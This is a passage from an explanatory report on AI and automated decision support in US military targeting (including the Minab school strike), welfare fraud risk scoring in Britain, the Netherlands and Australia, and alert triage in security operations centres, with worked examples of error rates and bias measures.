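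In the latest count, given in September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may never use it for targeting, because the military also uses it for logistics, supply chains and budgets.

At the same conference, Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The White House had given a similar total in April, including more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets. Neither figure shows how many of the targets an AI system proposed. Maven could have "helped" by finding a building, by ranking one that analysts had listed years earlier, or by working out which aircraft had enough fuel to reach it.

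Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 target recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites The Register. This claim is the hardest to interpret. At that rate, Maven would need 13 hours to recommend as many targets as the United States struck in the 38 days.

Whitworth had used the same number differently in May 2025. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), he said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". That is a goal for the system's users, and it includes decisions not to strike. The two statements could describe different things, but neither is a measurement from the war. General Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, gave a lower figure for the system he had helped build at CENTCOM. ABC 17 News quotes him as saying it could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

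### Minutes of review per target

These rates determine how long people can spend on each target. The military hasn't published how many reviewers it has, so this calculation assumes 20, each working 12 hours a day. The number is the size of the targeting cell in the Army's exercises. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day:

> minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ number of targets

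| Pace | Targets | Reviewers' time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the Iran campaign | 342 a day | 14,400 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Roughly the first day of the campaign | 1,000 a day | 14,400 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Recommendations at the rate attributed to Whitworth | 1,000 an hour | 1,200 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The last row assumes that all 20 reviewers are on duty in the same hour. If they split into day and night shifts of ten, each recommendation gets 36 seconds.

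Not every recommendation leads to a strike, and reviewers might reject most of the 1,000 at a glance and spend much longer on the rest. Real staffing could also be far higher than 20. Analysts may have studied a deliberate target for years before the war, and Albergotti reports that people normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But if two people have to examine every target, the time available for each examination halves.

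Extra review time helps only if reviewers have something new to look at. A reviewer who studies a seven-year-old photograph for 42 minutes will not see a wall built five years ago.

### Israel's Lavender system

The most serious public allegations of hurried review concern the Israeli military and predate the Iran war. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said that Lavender used data about people in Gaza to score how likely each was to belong to an armed group, and that the military used the scores to draw up lists of human targets. They said reviewers often approved a name within seconds, after checking little more than whether the target was a man.

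The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts differ mainly over how much authority the system had. If the officers are right, Lavender came close to deciding who was a target, because a check that takes seconds can correct very little. If the military is right, the system only informed analysts, who made their own judgements. Outsiders would need records of individual approvals to settle the question, and the military has not released them. American practice may differ, since Lavender reportedly rated people, while Maven mostly detects objects and handles lists of places.

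### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It describes the strike as the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

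Reported death tolls vary. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Other Iranian reports, which the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News relays in *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, give at least 155 dead, 120 of them children. In March the US government had not confirmed any figure, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

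The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single undivided site. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

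The American target database still listed the building as a military facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database. Staff also reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

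CENTCOM created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). The site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and was among those the system recommended for the first day.

Several later checks could have stopped the strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts about old intelligence, but that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify it, for "expediency". Analysts had not updated all the information when the strikes began. American targeting rules also include an optional step, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the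 first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

The Pentagon also had about 200 people working to prevent civilian harm, according to ProPublica. Their work included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, and CENTCOM's shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the strike looks like the kind of mistake the earlier programme was meant to prevent, but the officials who described the inquiry could not say whether a review by these specialists would have raised doubts about the school.

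### Stale data, speed and AI's part in the error

The evidence that the intelligence was out of date is strong. Accounts from March to October agree on this, and satellite images confirm that the site had changed about a decade earlier. Planning staff who trusted the same entry could have made the same mistake without AI.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, went further in March and blamed people, not AI. They said analysts had failed to recognise the changes or record them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error, because software can compare old and new images and search public information on a huge scale. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

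Bloomberg's sources said in September that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It was unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

These accounts can all be true. Some people left the entry wrong for years, and others may then have assumed that software would flag the error. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission, because they would have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was sound.

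CNN's account suggests a different failure. If the software issued warnings and officials bypassed them, they either trusted it too little or were in too much of a hurry to heed the warnings. The reports don't establish whether the platform with the alerts was Maven, a system connected to it or a separate one. Some staff might also have seen warnings that never reached others. The remedy depends on what went wrong, since adding more alerts won't help if officials already bypass them.

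Haste probably contributed, but AI was only part of the reason for it. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which the officials said shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven made such a plan easier to carry out by cutting much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

An invented example shows why volume matters even if the software makes no mistakes of its own. Suppose 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date, and reviewers catch 80% of those. If the military strikes 100 targets, it will on average hit 0.2 sites because of an outdated entry. If it strikes 1,000, it will hit two. If the extra work rushes reviewers and they catch only half of the outdated entries, it will hit five, 25 times as many as with 100 targets.

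Whether this happened at Minab is uncertain. With a list of 100 targets instead of 1,000, planners might have left the site out or looked at it more carefully. But the naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard was one of CENTCOM's priorities, so a site the database assigned to it could have been on a much shorter list too. Nobody outside the inquiry can calculate how much Maven affected the decision. No public evidence shows that an AI model independently identified the school as a military target.

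The report most likely to answer these questions remains unpublished. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth once the military had it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, unnamed sources said senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still not public.

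In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the Pentagon to release its own findings. The House version would require it to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion.

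Minab also partly supports the argument for data fusion. An analyst had noted the problem seven years before the strike, and a system that linked the note to the target database could have shown it to a reviewer. Palantir has since built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But Maven was already combining more than 150 kinds of data, and the warning about the school still never reached the commanders. The new functions could find a note like the one from 2019 only if Maven had access to the tool that held it.

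## Public administration: scoring people for investigation

Welfare offices can usually reverse a wrong benefit decision, but only if someone finds the mistake. Many offices use software to choose which people to check, so the software affects both who comes under suspicion and which mistakes the office finds.

### From old cases to a new suspicion

A risk score ranks people by how closely they resemble past cases of fraud or error. To build a scoring model, an office takes several thousand old applications and labels each one with what investigators concluded, such as "wrong" or "fine". Software then finds features that were more common among the wrong ones, such as a recent change of address, and gives each feature a weight. For each new application, the model adds up the weights of the features present to produce a score.

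An office can set a threshold instead of reviewing a fixed number of claims. Every claim that scores above the threshold goes to a caseworker, who may ask for bank statements or visit the claimant's home. If the caseworker finds a problem, the office can refuse payment, demand money back or impose a penalty. Otherwise it pays, though often later than it would have without the review.

The labels record what officials decided, which can differ from what happened. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), Britain's auditor general, Gareth Davies, disputes how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) classifies some errors. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, the DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though its own files show the other benefit. Davies thinks these are official errors. The DWP also wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid because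 of its own flawed guidance, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. A model trained on such records would treat the department's mistakes as signs of a risky claimant.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 2% of them, or 2,000, commit fraud. A model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,600 people and wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 honest recipients, so only about one flag in four is correct.

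These figures are invented, but the 2% is plausible. Fraud made up 2.2% of British benefit spending in the latest estimate, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister's written answer. That is a share of money, and the share of claimants who commit fraud could be higher or lower.

The model's overall accuracy would hide the problem. It classifies 94.7% of recipients correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly and catch no fraud.

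A different threshold changes the balance. The first and last rows below use further invented rates for the same 100,000 people.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest people flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 1,900 | 14,700 | 11% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |

Whether one correct flag in four is a good rate depends mostly on what happens to the three people flagged wrongly. Random checks would find fraud in only one case in 50, so the middle threshold saves caseworkers a great deal of time. Many people would accept that trade if a false flag delayed a payment by a day, but if the office stops payments before investigating, 4,900 honest people lose their income.

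### Missing labels and the feedback loop

An office can learn whether people committed fraud only by investigating them. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 recipients, of whom 200 commit fraud. The office distrusts the first district and investigates 1,000 people there at random, but only 200 in the second. It finds 20 frauds in the first and four in the second. If it labels everyone else as honest, the first district seems to have five times as much fraud. If the office uses a model trained on those labels to choose whom to investigate, it will investigate even more people in the first district and find more fraud there simply because it is checking more people.

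If the office trained the model only on people it had investigated, both districts would show the correct rate of 2%. But the model would still learn nothing about the kinds of people the office never investigates. If a new type of fraud spread among people with low scores, no caseworker would open their files, so their scores would stay low.

Random checks on people below the threshold can break this loop, but they take many investigations to find each fraud. At the middle threshold, 400 frauds remain among 93,500 unflagged recipients. An office that investigated 1,000 of these recipients at random would find about four frauds and intrude on about 996 honest people, but it could then estimate how many frauds its model misses.

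### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores.

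The greatest harm came from what the authority did after parents were flagged. It could stop payments while it investigated, and it often demanded a whole year's benefit back if parents had failed to pay or document a small part of their childcare costs. It also treated many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and denied them ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families suffered. Many had debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

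The affair came to light slowly. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented families who had used one childminding agency. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, along with a few members of parliament, then pressed for documents. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

An algorithm only partly caused the scandal, which people often cite as an algorithmic disaster. Investigators also suspected whole childminding agencies and pursued their customers as a group, without needing a score for each family. The harsh repayment rule applied regardless of how a family had come under suspicion. Nobody has shown how many families would have escaped without the model, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

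### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts without machine learning. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not give an explanation the agency accepted, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

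Averaging income over the year works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income (a simplified rule), she receives a bill for A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

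Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch would often get pay records from the employer. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. Automating the calculation let the government pursue far more people.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Recipients and journalists had been publicising false debts since the end of 2016, but the government defended the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. A royal commission later examined how officials and ministers had let the scheme continue.

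Robodebt was simple enough to check by hand with one casual worker's payslips. An auditor looking for biased training data or a badly chosen threshold would have found neither. A definition of AI that excludes simple automation would exclude one of the most harmful systems any welfare agency has used.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam designed its Smart Check model to avoid such failures. The model was supposed to send fewer welfare applicants to investigators, find problems in a higher share of those investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project in unusual detail, because the city shared its code and documents and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

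The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, ethnic background or another legally protected characteristic. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected for investigation than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model did not prevent this, because other features can stand in for it.

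What counts as bias depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

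The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures, and harder on Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose to equalise the third measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between the two groups.

It could not have equalised everything. Let p be the share of a group that needs investigation, c the share of those people whom the model catches, and d the share of flags that are wrong. Correct flags then make up pc of the group. Wrong flags make up pc × d/(1 − d), and dividing by the people who needed no investigation gives the last measure in the table:

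> false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × c

If two groups have the same c and d but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. The figures above imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. These shares come from labels that the city considered open to subjective interpretation, so some of the gap may come from the investigators' judgement.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among those who had not. This removed most of the nationality gap on the earlier applications, but full-time parents fared worse than before.

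The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In November the city announced that it would drop the project.

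The extra investigations probably resulted from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labeled as needing investigation, whereas the city's older process flagged only about 7% of recipients. If 7% is close to the true share and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 learned from evenly split data means only about a 9% chance that an applicant needs investigation. A higher threshold could have corrected for this. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, and a three-month pilot may be too short to distinguish a lasting pattern from chance.

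The harm was small compared with the Dutch national scandal, because the city tested the model before relying on it and stopped when the results were poor. But a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project before the pilot, and good engineering did not address their objection to this kind of scrutiny.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

Britain uses a similar model daily. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs before the first payment. The model scores these requests, and an employee of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews those it rates as high risk. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its assessment of the model's fairness, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

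The employee sees no score and isn't told that a model made the referral, which should limit automation bias and make it harder for officials to follow warnings selectively. DWP also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests, so some labels come from people the model did not flag.

The high-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random control sample. In the invented example, a flag at the middle threshold raised the chance of fraud about twelvefold. DWP's figure is a multiple, so the share of the model's referrals that are fraudulent depends on how common fraud is among all requests. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of referrals would be, and if 7% were, about 20% would be. The assessment gives neither the fraud rate among all requests nor the share of referrals that were fraudulent.

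It does compare groups, as in these examples:

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times | Aged 35–44 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | Aged 35–44 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | UK nationals |
| People reporting an illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | People reporting none |

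A referral counts as correct if the employee refused the advance. People aged 55 to 65 fared worst of these groups, with far more referrals and a smaller share of correct ones. An applicant of that age was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as one aged 35 to 44.

The result for non-UK nationals presents the same dilemma as in Amsterdam. Their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model was even-handed by that measure, but they faced more than twice as many wrong referrals per 1,000 requests. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities in age and nationality, but concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination. The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, later examined classified information and accepted that nationality is not a risk factor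 in the model. Other features could still act as proxies for nationality, as in Amsterdam.

A wrong referral usually causes only a short delay, with a median of one day for high-risk requests that employees approved. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which matters because people ask for advances when they are short of money.

The benefit also looks modest. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top official at the time, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is roughly £700 per rejection at most. DWP has not disclosed what the model costs, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

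DWP argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud, partly indirectly. It estimated advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so they don't firmly establish a fall. Schofield also wrote that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests were fraudulent, so the control sample evidently does not provide that measurement.

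Much of this information became public under pressure. DWP released an earlier internal analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom of information request, Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. The department promised to publish analyses of bias after a parliamentary committee criticised it, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

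In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and how many of those referrals had been upheld. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no figures for referrals or outcomes, although a DWP model scores requests for advances every day. The reply can be literally true if a request for an advance isn't a claim, or if an employee's review isn't a fraud investigation.

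DWP is now testing another model, which would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews found a payment error. That rate comes from the review programme as a whole, so DWP can use it as a baseline for the new model. If, for example, 40% of the claims the model picks contain errors, DWP could find as many errors with about half the reviews.

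### Officials without a model

The best argument for risk scores is that human judgment has faults too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city discovered this only because it needed something to compare Smart Check with. Officials working without a model can also reach different conclusions about similar files, and they may be unable to explain why they suspected someone.

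An auditor can repeat the same tests on a model many times, which would be very hard to do with a caseworker. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for eight demographic splits, three datasets, and versions from before and after the reweighting. But this access depended on the city's goodwill. The journalists had to trust figures the city calculated, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

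Because a single scoring model is consistent, it also applies the same mistake to everyone with the same features, as a credit model shared by many lenders does. This makes the mistake easier to detect and correct in an audit, but worse for those people until someone corrects it.

An office also chooses what its model detects. According to the National Audit Office, British claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025–26 because they had not told DWP about circumstances that entitled them to more, and officials mistakenly underpaid claimants by another £1.2 billion. The same method could rank claims by the chance that someone is getting too little, and a claimant flagged in error would then get an unnecessary phone call.

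## Security operations: sorting alerts and responding automatically

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Large companies, government bodies and infrastructure operators run their own or hire a specialist firm. A SOC's tools produce more alerts than its staff can read, so software increasingly selects the ones they see. Someone wrongly investigated by a welfare office can complain, but if a SOC's software wrongly dismisses a sign of an attack, the only person able to notice the mistake may be the attacker, who has good reason not to report it.

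### From an alert to a response

Suppose an employee's account at a water company logs in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m. and then downloads 4,000 files. One tool raises an alert about the login and another about the downloads. AI can group the two alerts into one incident because they involve the same account. A model then estimates how likely the incident is to need investigation. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system closes the incident as harmless, and no analyst sees it.

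If the incident stays open, a language model can summarise it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes building an AI assistant inside a working security operations centre, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Those that analysts wrote with a model's help were easier to read and could save effort.

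Software can also respond to the incident by disabling the account or cutting the laptop off from the rest of the network. If the employee was only working on holiday, she might lose an hour of work. But cutting off a computer that control-room staff use to watch the pumps could do more harm than the attack, so the software may need a person's approval for some machines but not others.

### The closed alert

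In this invented example, a security operations center (SOC) receives 10,000 alerts a day, including one for each of 10 real attacks. Software closes 9,000 alerts and leaves open 95% of the alerts from real attacks.

| | Closed by software | Left open for analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 8,999.5 | 990.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

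The software mistakenly closes the alert for one real attack every two days. It looks very good by most other measures, since it removes 90% of the workload and more than 99.99% of the alerts it closes are harmless. Only about one in 105 of the alerts it leaves open is real, because attacks are rare. Most welfare flags can be wrong for the same reason, since what they are meant to detect is also rare.

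Analysts soon notice the false alarms in their queue and can ask for a stricter filter. But nobody opens the other 9,000 alerts, which the software handles by itself. Those stay on file as harmless unless later damage leads someone to check them.

The SOC could check a random 1% of the closed alerts, or 90 a day. Analysts would then find a real attack among them about once every 200 days, and in that time the software would have closed the alerts for 100 real attacks. At ten minutes per alert, each discovery would take 3,000 hours of work.

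Analysts can find more lost attacks with the same number of checks if they know where mistakes are likely. Suppose half of the lost attacks are among rare types of alert, which account for 500 of the 9,000 alerts. If analysts spend half of their 90 daily checks on those types, they will find a lost attack about every 42 days.

A SOC can estimate the miss rate much sooner by staging attacks. Many organisations have a red team, security staff who play the part of attackers. If the red team sets off 200 alerts and the software closes 10 of them, the SOC has a rough estimate of 5% within days. That estimate covers only the kinds of attack the red team thought to try.

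### Closed alerts at Sophos

The security company Sophos, which runs a security operations centre (SOC) for other organisations, has measured what its software misses in live use. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' decisions. Its score for a new alert depends heavily on how often analysts have recently investigated similar alerts, especially for the same customer.

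Over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. At that rate, the hypothetical security operations center would miss about one attack a week.

To measure this, Sophos sent analysts a sample of alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, oversampling rare categories. When retraining the model, the company excluded alerts that the system had closed, to avoid the kind of feedback loop that welfare offices face.

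The system missed fewer than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also set off other alerts that the system handled correctly. A real attack can therefore have several chances to be noticed, unlike the attacks in the invented example. The extra chances help less if the model misjudges every alert in the series for the same reason.

Two of the three authors work for Sophos, but the figure's main weakness is that it is measured against analysts' judgements, which can be wrong. If an analyst also mistakes a sampled attack for harmless activity, the system's closure counts as correct. Turcotte and colleagues traced both missed events to alerts that analysts had mislabelled, and the system can repeat such mistakes on similar alerts.

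### Language models as investigators

The Sophos system uses conventional machine learning. Newer systems use language-model agents, which can search an organisation's records before deciding about an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs on 1,247 alerts from a simulated network, 225 of them related to an attack. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

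The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having a model review its own conclusion introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and in another it corrected 25 but reversed 132.

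The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence for closing an alert than for sending it to an analyst. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

That improvement may not carry over to other attacks. Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line instruction to escalate every such error would have missed five attack alerts, while the new system missed about seven. The failures of the five common designs are more informative, because those agents dismissed many alerts that this instruction would have kept open.

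A different agent missed only 14 of 475 real attacks (about 3%) in *SIR-Bench* (2026), but it also wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts (about 27%) to analysts. That may be tolerable in a test where most alerts are real. In the invented SOC, with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, the same rate would mean about 2,660 false alarms a day for analysts.

### How analysts use AI assistants

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at the security company eSentire, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common request, at 31%, was for help with computer commands, usually an explanation of what a command did. Another 22% concerned writing and editing. The analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

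These analysts used the model much as other people use a chatbot. They opened it in a browser and could ignore it, and it had no access to the company's internal systems, so it was not embedded in their work. The study covered volunteers at one company and didn't measure whether they worked faster or more accurately.

Microsoft has tested its own products in randomised trials. According to Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO*, security professionals with a generative AI assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that analysts new to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate.

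The largest reported gain comes from an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts using Microsoft's agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and that the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Part of the first gain came from the order of the queue. The measure counts only the malicious emails analysts find, so going from two to 13 an hour is a 6.5-fold increase even if five more remain unreviewed at the bottom of the queue.

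Security practitioners seem more worried about missed attacks than they used to be. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the usual complaint in this work, but as the interviewees delegated more to language models, they worried that people would rely on the models too much and miss attacks. They were still strongly inclined to adopt the models because competitive pressure left few alternatives.

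### Automated response in British infrastructure

Adoption looks further advanced in Bridewell's *Cyber Security in Critical National Infrastructure 2026 Research Report* (2026), a survey of 600 people responsible for cyber security in British critical infrastructure. Of these, 36% said their organisations used agentic AI to automate incident response, 35% to hunt for threats, and 33% to adapt security settings. Bridewell, which sells security services, paid the research firm Censuswide to carry out the survey in December 2025.

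The question defined agentic AI as systems "capable of autonomous decision-making and action", so an organisation whose system can act alone could answer yes even if staff approve every action. "Automating incident response" could mean anything from opening a support ticket to shutting down a server. Like the 2026 figures for British finance, the 36% is a share of organisations, not decisions. Bridewell also adds the 36% and the 33% to get 69% for "response-focused" uses, which counts some organisations twice because respondents could choose several answers.

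Bridewell's survey and the interviews may both be accurate, because an organisation can let software isolate laptops while its analysts refuse to let a language model analyse an incident. Security for industrial equipment is probably behind security for office computers. Anthony Young, Bridewell's chief executive, says in Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* that security for operational technology is always five to ten years behind. His company insists in its report on human oversight of safety-critical decisions.

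### The cost of refusing automation

Defenders argue that attacks now move too fast for manual review. Martin Riley, Bridewell's chief technology officer, says attackers can start stealing data within minutes of first access. Organisations in the survey reported taking about ten hours on average to respond to data theft and nine to respond to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. If a thief needs 40 minutes to copy the files, even a perfect decision by an analyst ten hours later is too late to stop the theft. The response times are the respondents' own estimates, and the claim about minutes comes from a company that sells faster response, but the argument for responding faster doesn't depend on the exact figures.

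Staff shortages are another argument for automation. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey by the training organisation SANS in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and writes that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the breach at the American retailer Target as an example of a real attack overlooked among irrelevant alerts, even though security products had raised alerts about it.

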